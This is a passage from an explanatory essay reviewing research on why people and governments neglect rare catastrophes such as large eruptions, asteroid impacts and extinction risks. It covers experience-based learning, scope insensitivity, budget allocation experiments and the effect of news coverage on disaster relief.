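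In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss the objection that the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on a description is mostly due to luck in the draws. A student who never sees the large loss does not know about it, and so has not misjudged its importance. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), examined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but that some of it remained even when people had seen the outcomes in almost exactly the right proportions. The objection changes little for disasters, because a public that has never seen a huge eruption is in the same position as a student who has never drawn the large loss.

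The effect is larger when people choose between a safe option and a risky one. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff report an average difference of 18.7 percentage points for such choices, but only 7 points when both options are risky. Paying for protection is closer to the first case. But these experiments are games for small sums, with outcomes far more frequent than a global catastrophe, so they are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

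### What a lifetime is likely to contain

The same arithmetic applies to eruptions. If the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption is 1 in 6 per century, the chance of a century without one is 5/6. Assuming the risk is constant and eruptions are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is the square root of 5/6, or about 91 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for the other hazards, using the probabilities in the previous section.

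| Event | Share of 50-year periods without one |
|---|---|
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | 19 to 61% |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | 91% |
| Super-eruption | 99.7% |
| Impact of a 1-kilometre asteroid | 99.99% |

Some volcanic eruptions are so rare that the expected number in 50 years is about 0.09. Someone who judged the risk only by the past 50 years would usually conclude that these eruptions do not happen, and would worry too little. In the other 9 per cent of cases, that person would worry far too much, because even one eruption is about eleven times the expected number.

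Waiting for more experience is not practical. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that if a vaccine causes seizures in 2 children out of 10,000, a doctor would have to give about 23,000 doses to be 99 per cent sure of seeing a case. To be equally sure of seeing a magnitude 7 eruption, a person would have to live for about 2,500 years. Even the 211 years since Tambora without another eruption of that size are only weak evidence about the risk. If the chance is 1 in 6 per century, a gap that long has a probability of 68 per cent, and if eruptions were twice as frequent, the probability would still be 46 per cent.

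### Flood insurance after a flood

People respond after a disaster, but usually not for long. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured this using the number of flood insurance policies in each US town each year. The data cover 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 for which the president declared a disaster. Gallagher compared policies per resident before and after a flood, controlling for lasting differences between towns and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

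Compared with the year before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per resident in flooded towns was 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and 9 per cent higher a year later. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Price cannot explain the rise, because the federal government sets the premiums and does not raise them for homes that have flooded. People bought as much extra insurance after floods that did little damage as after floods that did a lot.

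Some increase would be reasonable if a flood gave residents new information about their risk. But most towns have decades of flood records, so one more flood should change the estimate only slightly. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. After another year with a flood, a resident who uses the full record would raise the estimated risk from 10 per cent a year to about 12 per cent. A resident who remembers only the last ten years, which included one flood, would raise it from 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and would lower it again as the floods became less recent. Gallagher found that the rise and fall in insurance fitted the second resident's way of estimating risk much better.

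It is less clear whether people forget or whether those who remember move away. Insurance fell back faster in growing towns, which have more newcomers, but counties with high rates of migration did not differ reliably from the rest. Insurance also does not always fall back. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that after one large storm the extra insurance disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. People outside the zone may have learned something that their maps had not shown.

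A response that lasts nine years can do some good against floods, because the typical county in Gallagher's data had three floods in 18 years. Magnitude 7 eruptions come about 600 years apart, so if concern faded as quickly after an eruption, people would be concerned about 1.5 per cent of the time. They would probably remember a famine caused by an eruption for longer than a flood, but the memory would need to last for many generations to make much difference.

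### False alarms and near misses

People also learn from disasters that almost happen, and may conclude that there is little to fear. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of South Koreans, who carry on as usual although North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear test explosions between 1984 and March 2020. Each test that leads to no attack is like another harmless click in the experiment. South Koreans did react quickly to COVID-19, and Hertwig and Wulff suggest they did so because an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had disrupted daily life there in 2015.

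The comparison is only suggestive, because a missile test is not the same as a war that nearly started. South Korea's government had also learned from MERS, so its reaction may have been due more to preparation than to public concern.

Gallagher's data include something closer to a near miss, and it led people to buy more insurance. When a flood hit a county but spared a particular town, the number of policies per resident in that town rose by 2 to 3 per cent and stayed higher for about five years. Towns in the same television market as a flood also bought more insurance, whatever their distance from it, and their increase was about a third as large as in the flooded towns. In these cases, people nearby had suffered losses and local news showed the damage, whereas the missile tests harmed nobody in South Korea. A near miss may reassure people if nobody is harmed but alarm them if others are.

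This matters for volcanoes because most eruptions are small. Someone can see many reports of eruptions without seeing one that affected food supplies on another continent, which is the danger at issue. If people respond to eruptions as they did to the buttons in the experiments, this would make them less worried about large eruptions, but that is a guess.

### Why climate change did not alarm people

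Climate change seemed to cause little fear in the early 2000s, even though scientists had described its dangers in detail. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people protect themselves mainly when they are worried, and that they worry more from personal experience than from statistics. At the time, few people in most regions had suffered serious harm they could connect with global warming. Climate scientists were more worried because many had observed changes in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and their training had taught them to take statistics seriously.

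This complicates the laboratory finding that reading about a rare outcome made people give it more weight. Weber argues that descriptions alarm people mainly when the danger seems catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfamiliar. Gradual warming seems familiar, and people may think they can avoid it, for example by moving from Miami to Vancouver. Some people also ignore small probabilities when they read about them, as when they decline subsidised flood insurance. A description can therefore lead people to exaggerate a risk or to dismiss it, and the experiments with points and cents do not show which will happen with a real disaster.

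Even people who worry about a risk may not do enough about it. Weber found that American farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, protect themselves against price changes or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one. They apparently felt less need to do anything else once they had done something.

Weber expected people to become more concerned as the damage became obvious, though possibly too late. A hurricane or coastal flood could raise concern, but only if the public believed that warming had caused it. Climate finance has depended less on public concern, because much of it is private spending that also benefits the buyer.

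### The tragedy of the uncommons

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives three main reasons why people neglect catastrophes so rare that societies have no chance to learn from them. This problem differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which many people use a shared resource, such as a fishery, and each gains by taking more until they ruin it. Communities that see the damage to a shared resource can learn to cooperate.

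One reason is unavailability. When people cannot recall examples of a danger, they think it unlikely or do not think of it at all, which is the reverse of the effect that Lichtenstein and colleagues described. Another is numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths. The last is weak deterrence. A company that endangers others normally takes care partly because it might have to pay for the harm, but this incentive is weaker if the disaster could destroy the courts, the claimants and the company itself.

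Deterrence weakens when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. That is also the most it has a financial reason to spend on prevention, a thousandth of what would be justified for the world as a whole. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that might release a virus. Nobody causes an eruption or an asteroid impact, so the nearest equivalent there is an official who fails to prepare and expects never to be held accountable.

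Wiener also argues that precautions against a catastrophe are better justified by the lack of any chance to learn from it than by uncertainty, the reason people often give. Uncertainty surrounds many ordinary risks too, and societies can usually correct their mistakes about those as they learn more. The lack of a chance to learn does not justify every precaution, since a measure against one catastrophe could make another more likely.

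Asteroid funding is hard to explain this way. No living person has experienced a catastrophic impact, and 50 years without a catastrophe is more likely for asteroids than for any other hazard in the table. If lack of experience led to neglect, asteroids should get the least money, but the main American budget for them is several times the one for volcanoes.

One possible answer is that people can imagine an asteroid impact without having seen one. The availability heuristic has included imagined examples from the start, so a film or a picture of a crater might have the same effect as a memory. But this makes the theory too flexible, because any funding level can be explained by assuming afterward that people could or could not imagine the hazard. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure how easily people can imagine each disaster before looking at the budgets. Eruptions are also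 easy to picture, so ease of imagining may not explain differences in funding between asteroids and volcanoes.

The experiments suggest another explanation, which is that people know large asteroid impacts only from descriptions, which can make a rare event seem more important, but know volcanoes partly from eruptions that did them no harm. This would fit the two budgets, but so would many other explanations, and the officials who set those budgets learn about both hazards largely from reports. Wiener observes that experts worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, and often less about familiar dangers. A hazard that few voters think about can still receive money if concerned experts persuade an agency or a legislature to fund work on it.

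## How people weigh deaths and divide a budget among risks

The expected loss from a disaster depends on how likely it is and how many people it would harm, but people's responses often hardly change when the number of victims changes greatly. This is called scope insensitivity. The best-known evidence for it comes from a survey about birds.

### What people would pay to save birds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government's claim for damages to rely on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm. The company hired economists to test whether surveys of this kind gave sensible answers.

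In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned visitors to two shopping malls about migratory waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil. The experiment is sometimes mistakenly called the seabird study. Each person read that covering the ponds would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and stated how much they would pay for the covers.

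| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean payment by only 10 per cent, and in most of the statistical tests a difference that small could easily have been due to chance. Samples at least twice as large might have detected a slight increase. A companion experiment comparing small oil spills with spills of every size had similar results.

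Exxon stood to gain from evidence that such surveys were unreliable, although Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass this simple test. The researchers also left out 29 per cent of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or refused on principle to pay. The conclusion was the same when they selected the answers in other ways.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, list other studies with similar results. In one, co-written by another economist from Exxon's team, residents of four western US states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. People in Britain would pay 29 per cent more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. In a study of drinking water, a risk 600 times as large raised payments about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.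 People sometimes take the numbers into account, but their payments grow far more slowly than the harm.

### Valuation or attitude

The survey seems to show that people value 200,000 birds about as much as 2,000. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people picture a typical case, such as an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and use the dollar figure to express how they feel about it rather than to value the birds. The number of birds does not change the picture, so it has little effect on the payment.

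Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public problems. Some visitors said how much they would pay towards a solution, and others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a solution or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. All four measures ranked the problems in much the same order, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. The payments therefore seem to measure much the same thing as ratings of importance, which nobody would expect to rise a hundredfold with the number of birds.

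Kahneman and colleagues also consider two standard economic explanations. The first is that people cannot afford to pay a hundred times as much, but the sums are too small for that to matter. The second is that saving some birds, or cleaning some lakes, satisfies most of the demand for saving or cleaning the rest. They find the second implausible because it implies that polluters could keep the public content by cleaning only a few of Ontario's lakes.

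A better defence of the public is that each person in the bird survey saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of dead waterfowl. Numbers have more effect when the same person judges several cases, but people seem to add the numbers to their feelings instead of multiplying the two. In one experiment, a steeper fall in an animal population raised the importance people gave the problem by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied, the steeper fall would have made a bigger difference for the popular species.

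Comparing problems can also reverse priorities. Among people who had seen only one problem, those asked about coral reefs expected more satisfaction from helping than those asked about a type of cancer among the elderly. The order reversed among people who had already seen the other problem. A government whose agencies each consider only their own hazard may therefore set different priorities from one that compares hazards directly.

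If Kahneman and colleagues are right, the survey does not measure how much anyone values a bird, and the payments people state in such surveys are a poor basis for a budget. The result still matters for public spending, because voters and donors express attitudes too. If those attitudes depend on how people picture a typical victim, a disaster that would kill a hundred times as many people as another may attract little more support.

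### Numbing

People may care more as the death toll rises, but each further death may add less concern than the one before. Slovic (2023, first published in 2007) compares this to eyesight in *If I look at the mass I will never act*. In some experiments, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If concern about deaths followed the same square-root pattern, a disaster that killed 100 million people would cause only ten times as much concern as one that killed 1 million. The square root is only an illustration, since nobody has established how concern grows with the number of deaths.

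One experiment asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People apparently judged partly by the share of victims saved, but not by that alone, because the share they required fell from 60 per cent for the smaller threat to 34 per cent for the larger one.

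Concern can even fall as the number of victims rises. In an Israeli experiment that Slovic describes, people gave more towards treatment for one sick child than for a group of eight, although the total cost was the same. But when people had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. As in the studies of animals, the number of victims mattered more when people could compare the options.

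These experiments concern real or imagined patients who need help now, so they are only indirect evidence about disasters that may never happen. Quist, in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, still applies numbing to asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, much as Wiener applies it to rare catastrophes in general. Numbing could help explain why societies spend little on all of these risks compared with everyday problems. It doesn't explain differences between catastrophes well, because asteroids and volcanoes could both kill enormous numbers of people yet receive different amounts of money.

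### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Numbing concerns the number of deaths, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate these two losses. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented the public with a version that had three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

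A catastrophe could kill no one, 80 per cent of people, or everyone. Someone who counts only deaths will think the step from no deaths to 80 per cent is worse than the step from 80 per cent to everyone, because it adds four times as many deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will think the step to extinction is worse, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this second answer as finding extinction uniquely bad.

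They asked the question only of people who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, as most did. They also varied the wording in several ways. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
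| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths. The zebra version makes those deaths less distressing and the sterility version removes them. More people found extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the effect of sterility in the United States was small enough that it could be due to chance. The reminder doubled the percentage in both countries, so many people had probably not thought about later generations, but it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The version with a happy future draws attention to the future and also changes what that future would be like.

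Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who thought reducing existential risk was the most important cause. In the basic version, 86 per cent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. They may have joined the cause because they already believed this, or they may have learned the argument for it after joining.

The public's answers could help explain why spending on extinction risks is low. They are less relevant to spending on a magnitude 7 eruption, because most of humanity would survive it.

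### Neglect of probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for when people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. A small risk of something frightening may then receive too much money. An experiment described in Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* seems to fit this idea. Business students due to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. They would pay the most for the policy least likely to pay out, perhaps because an attack on a particular flight is easier to picture.

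With extinction, people seem to make the opposite error, requiring a very high probability before they would put preventing it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, even a 5 per cent chance means an expected loss of 400 million lives. But the median respondent said the chance would have to be 30 per cent in the American survey, or 40 per cent in the Chinese one, for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority.

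Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Asked only about extinction, 63 per cent of American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who judged by expected deaths and answered 80 per cent for the city should answer 0.01 per cent for extinction. Considering the city first lowered the median probability that participants required for extinction, but only from 20 per cent to 9.5 per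 cent. These participants gave extinction no higher priority over issues such as healthcare than the other participants did.

In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The training did not change their priorities either, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among untrained participants.

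People's priorities therefore seem to depend little on the probabilities they state. This is only weak evidence of probability neglect, because other reasons could explain it. Some may think that those suffering now have a stronger claim to help. In one survey, 92 per cent agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they may have doubted that anyone knew which measures would work.

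### Dividing a budget to survive several risks

Questions about priorities have no agreed right answer, but Elga and colleagues devised a budgeting problem that has one. In it, several independent risks each threaten to end humanity, so humanity's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each risk.

Raising a low chance of survival is especially worthwhile because the chances of surviving independent risks multiply. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6 per cent. Raising the 40 per cent to 80 per cent gives only 4% × 80% = 3.2 per cent, even though it is an increase of 40 percentage points rather than 5.

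In the general problem, let *s* be the chance of surviving a risk before any spending, and *a* the increase in that chance from each unit of money. Spending *v* on the risk raises the chance of survival to s + av. The proportional gain from the next unit is

a/(s + av) = 1/(s/a + v).

The next unit should go where this gain is largest, which is where s/a + v is smallest. This applies the equal-marginal-return rule to a product. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest s/a, until its s/a + v matches that of the risk with the next-lowest s/a. The two then share the money equally until they match a third.

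Suppose the budget is 1. For risk A, *s* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.4, so *s/a* is 1.25. For risk B, *s* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.3, so *s/a* is 2. The first 0.75 of the budget should go to A, which raises A's total to 2 to match B's. The remaining 0.25 should be split equally, so A receives 0.875 in all and B receives 0.125.

| Division of the budget | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
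|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 50% | 60% | 30.0% |
| Even split | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 0.875 to A, 0.125 to B | 85% | 63.75% | 54.2% |
| Everything to A | 90% | 60% | 54.0% |
| Everything to B | 50% | 90% | 45.0% |

An even split is 1.7 percentage points worse than the best split here. Giving everything to A is only 0.2 points worse, so the exact division matters much less than recognising that A should get most of the money.

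### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues gave problems like this to 2,072 Americans across two experiments. In the first, 783 people each imagined running an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided $100 million among three risks. Each person did this for six problems drawn from a set of 120. For each risk, they read the probability of the disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it.

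People divided the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks ranges from 0, when one risk gets all the money, to about 1.10, when each gets the same amount. The mean was 1.03 for participants and 0.83 for the best divisions. For example, a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent has an entropy of 1.03, and a split of 68, 21 and 11 per cent has an entropy of 0.83. If the 1.03 describes the average answer to each problem, part of the gap may come from averaging, because uneven divisions that favour different risks can average out to an even one.

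Participants also gave too little extra money to risks with low chances of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula with separate weights for survival and responsiveness to money. Participants' weight on survival was 0.97, about a quarter of the 3.63 for the best divisions. Their weight on responsiveness was much closer to the best, at 2.39 compared with 2.98, which shows that they had noticed which risks responded to money.

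One possible explanation is that they were adding chances instead of multiplying them, but then they should have given everything to the most responsive risk, and they did not. People may also underestimate how quickly several risks add up to a large one. Yudkowsky cites evidence that people overestimate the 48 per cent chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90 per cent, will all happen.

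The second experiment tested whether describing the same problems differently would help. One group of 797 people read the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of it happening. Another 492 people also read how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to preventing that disaster. In the example above, this factor is 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, which makes it clear that A should come first.

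Neither description improved the answers. The average divisions were similar to those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and the weight on survival was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. The extra factor seems to have confused people, because 59 per cent of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

Elga and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing people complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that people don't have to do the multiplication themselves. The study's participants were members of the public, and officials who set budgets might do better.

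### Asteroids and eruptions

The chances of survival in these problems were often low, whereas most real catastrophes are unlikely in any given year. The average yearly chance is about 1 in 600 for a magnitude 7 eruption and 1 in 700,000 for a 1-kilometre asteroid impact. If "survival" means getting through the year without the event, *s* is 0.9983 for the eruption and 0.9999986 for the asteroid. These values differ by less than 0.2 per cent, so s/a depends almost entirely on *a*. The rule then amounts to funding whatever responds most to money, and people's weak response to low survival odds does little harm.

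The size of a risk still limits how much spending can reduce it. Eliminating the asteroid risk would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 700,000. Preventing the worldwide harm from just one in every thousand magnitude 7 eruptions, which might require emergency food supplies, would lower it slightly more, by 1 in 600,000.

Over a century the chances are much higher, but the product is then the wrong measure for most of these events. Humanity would survive a pandemic like COVID-19 or an eruption like Tambora and would still benefit from avoiding the next disaster, so the losses should be added, as in an ordinary calculation of expected loss. Multiplication suits extinction risks, but it changes little if those risks are small. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was a 6 per cent chance of extinction this century. If that is right, the chance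 of surviving any single risk is at least 94 per cent, and differences in *s* could change s/a by only about 6 per cent.

The tendency to divide money evenly could do more harm, because an even split gives as much to the risk that spending reduces least as to the one it reduces most. But in the experiments, every dollar spent on a given risk did the same amount of good. In practice, each extra dollar usually does less good than the last, which is a good reason to spread money more widely, so the tendency may do less harm outside the laboratory. It also cannot explain the budgets for real hazards, which are far from even.

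## How news coverage selects hazards and moves relief money

News coverage is as uneven as the budgets. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of death in the United States in 2023 with those covered by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 per cent of the deaths studied but received 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people there that year.

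The comparison covers 15 causes, which together accounted for about three-quarters of American deaths. Our World in Data counted only articles that named a cause several times, to leave out passing mentions such as those in obituaries. The three outlets differ politically but divided their coverage similarly, so political bias is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Why some deaths make news

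Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily report on these deaths would always look the same. A murder or a plane crash is a new event, and its victims have names, faces and stories that journalists can tell. Readers are more likely to click on such stories, and news organisations need readers. Our World in Data does not think coverage should match deaths exactly, because a newspaper full of articles about kidney failure would soon go out of business.

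In a test described in Isch's *Death in the news*, changes in the number of deaths from fourteen causes in the United States from 1999 to 2020 explained only about 2 per cent of the changes in their news coverage. If the purpose of news is to report change, coverage of a cause should at least grow when it kills more people. The test used 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. Newspapers published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

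The content of coverage also differs by risk. In a sample of 1,540 articles, Isch found that those about homicide and other sensational risks often discussed laws and policies, while those about chronic illness mostly discussed diet, exercise and other things individuals can do. This may lead readers to expect the government to deal with murder but patients to deal with diabetes themselves, though the study did not measure readers' views.

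It is less certain that uneven coverage makes people misjudge risks. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33 per cent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely or never did. But people who already worry about crime, or live where there is more of it, may follow crime news more closely. Pachur's reanalysis, described earlier, found no link between media coverage and people's estimates of deaths. Pachur accepts that the media can influence how people see risks, but not that skewed reporting necessarily skews their judgement (quoted in Becker, 2024).

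### Which foreign disasters get reported

Journalists are similarly selective about disasters abroad. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. For 3,769 disasters since 2016, they measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned the affected country in the three days after each disaster began.

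| Type of disaster | Average rise in foreign coverage of the country |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological accident, such as a transport crash | 2.9% |
| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought or extreme temperature | No reliable rise |

Coverage rose sharply once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. It also depended on social ties between countries, measured partly by Facebook friendships (University of Bonn, *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention*, 2026). Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that German outlets would respond about equally to a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh, 62 in Mexico or 43 in Italy. These predictions are rough because the model explained only about 19 per cent of the variation in coverage.

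The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. In the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026), Fetzer warns that weak coverage of disasters linked to climate change may make climate change seem less urgent. The evidence is better for floods than for droughts because a flood usually has a clear beginning. A drought develops over months, and the study would not count articles published in its third month. Fetzer and Garg got similar results when they looked at a week on either side of the starting date, but even that period is too short to capture most coverage of a drought.

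### The Olympics as a natural experiment

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days after that report, the American ambassador declared the storm a disaster, and its victims received relief.

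*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg's 2007 study of whether news coverage affects relief, opens with these storms. They examined 5,212 natural disasters that occurred in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each, they recorded whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN covered it and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief. The networks covered about 10 per cent of the disasters, and the office responded to 19 per cent.

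Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief, but this correlation does not show that the coverage caused the relief. A severe disaster attracts both journalists and aid, and the recorded numbers of people killed or affected capture only part of its severity. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert journalists. Either process would link coverage to relief even if coverage had no effect on officials' decisions.

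Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that changed the amount of coverage but was unrelated to how much help the victims needed. The Olympic Games met this condition because they reduce the time available for other news without changing how severe, for example, a flood in Asia is. During the Games, the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day in programmes that mostly lasted half an hour.

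They also measured how busy the news was at other times. For each day, they calculated how many minutes a typical broadcast spent on its first three stories, then averaged this over the 40 days after each disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, the daily figure was 16.5 minutes, the highest that year. Both measures allowed for differences between countries, years, months and types of disaster.

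| Circumstance | Fall in the chance of coverage | Fall in the chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the Olympics | 5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the first three stories | 4 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

Disasters in busy and quiet news periods did not differ systematically in the number of people killed or affected, so milder disasters do not explain the result. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster in the busiest period had to kill about six times as many people as one in the quietest. During the Olympics, it had to kill about three times as many as at an ordinary time.

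A big story might distract officials as well as journalists, and relief could then fall for reasons unrelated to coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by excluding the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the Olympic effect on relief was just as strong. They also excluded the busiest third of each year, when officials were most likely to be preoccupied. The estimates stayed about the same size or grew, but they became much less precise because there were fewer disasters to compare.

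These checks make news coverage the most plausible explanation, but they don't show how coverage affects relief. Viewers may press politicians to act, politicians may want credit for helping, or officials may take a news report as a sign that the public cares.

### Two estimates of the effect

The busy-news figures give a rough estimate of how much news coverage raises the chance of relief. If busy periods lower the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3, about three in every four disasters that lose coverage also lose relief. A fuller calculation, which uses both measures and allows for severity, puts the increase at 68 percentage points. The standard error is 25 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 18 points to more than 100, the most a probability can change. Coverage clearly seems to matter for these disasters, but the size of its effect is very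 uncertain.

The average effect across all disasters is much smaller. When Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters with similar numbers of people killed and affected, the 29-point difference in relief fell to between 13 and 16 points. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects severity that the records miss. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average.

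Both estimates can be right because they apply to different disasters. The United States was certain to send relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whatever the networks broadcast, and it would ignore many small landslides even if they made the news. Coverage can change the decision only for disasters between these extremes. The larger estimate comes from disasters that the networks would cover on a slow news day but drop on a busy one, and officials are often undecided about these same disasters.

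Suppose that 15 out of 100 disasters would receive relief only if they made the news. Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by an average of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 14 of the 100 would make the news only in a quiet period, and that 10 of those 14 are among the 15 that need coverage to get relief. Among those 14, coverage would raise the chance of relief by 10/14, or about 71 percentage points.

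### Relief and preparedness

The study covers relief, so it does not show whether coverage makes governments spend more on preparedness. It compares disasters that happened when the news was busy with those that happened when it was quiet, so its method cannot be used for a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated the effect only on whether the office gave relief, not on how much it gave.

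In the period studied, an ambassador could release up to $25,000 in relief by declaring a disaster, and larger sums might follow. Preparing for a global catastrophe, by contrast, may require a legislature to approve millions of dollars every year for decades. Most news coverage is too brief to keep up pressure for that long. Of the disasters that made the evening news, 85 per cent appeared on only one day.

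Eisensee and Strömberg did not test whether coverage affects domestic policy in similar ways. They think it probably does, though perhaps less strongly because people know more about conditions in their own country.

### Eruptions and droughts

Volcanic eruptions are unusually likely to make the news. The last column of the table shows how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as an eruption that killed one person, if the disasters were otherwise alike.

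| Type of disaster | Share that made the news | Share that received relief | Deaths needed to match one in an eruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The introduction to Eisensee and Strömberg's paper gives a figure of 40,000 for droughts, but their detailed results show it is for food shortages. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) labels it correctly.

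These ratios are much less certain than they look. In the underlying calculation, a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about 14 percentage points, while an eruption is 47 points more likely to be covered than a drought with the same death toll. A drought therefore needs more than three tenfold increases in deaths to match an eruption's chance of coverage, which gives the ratio of 2,395. If the difference were 37 points, which is well within the margin of error, the ratio would be about 450. An eruption would still be far more likely to make the news than a drought that killed as many people.

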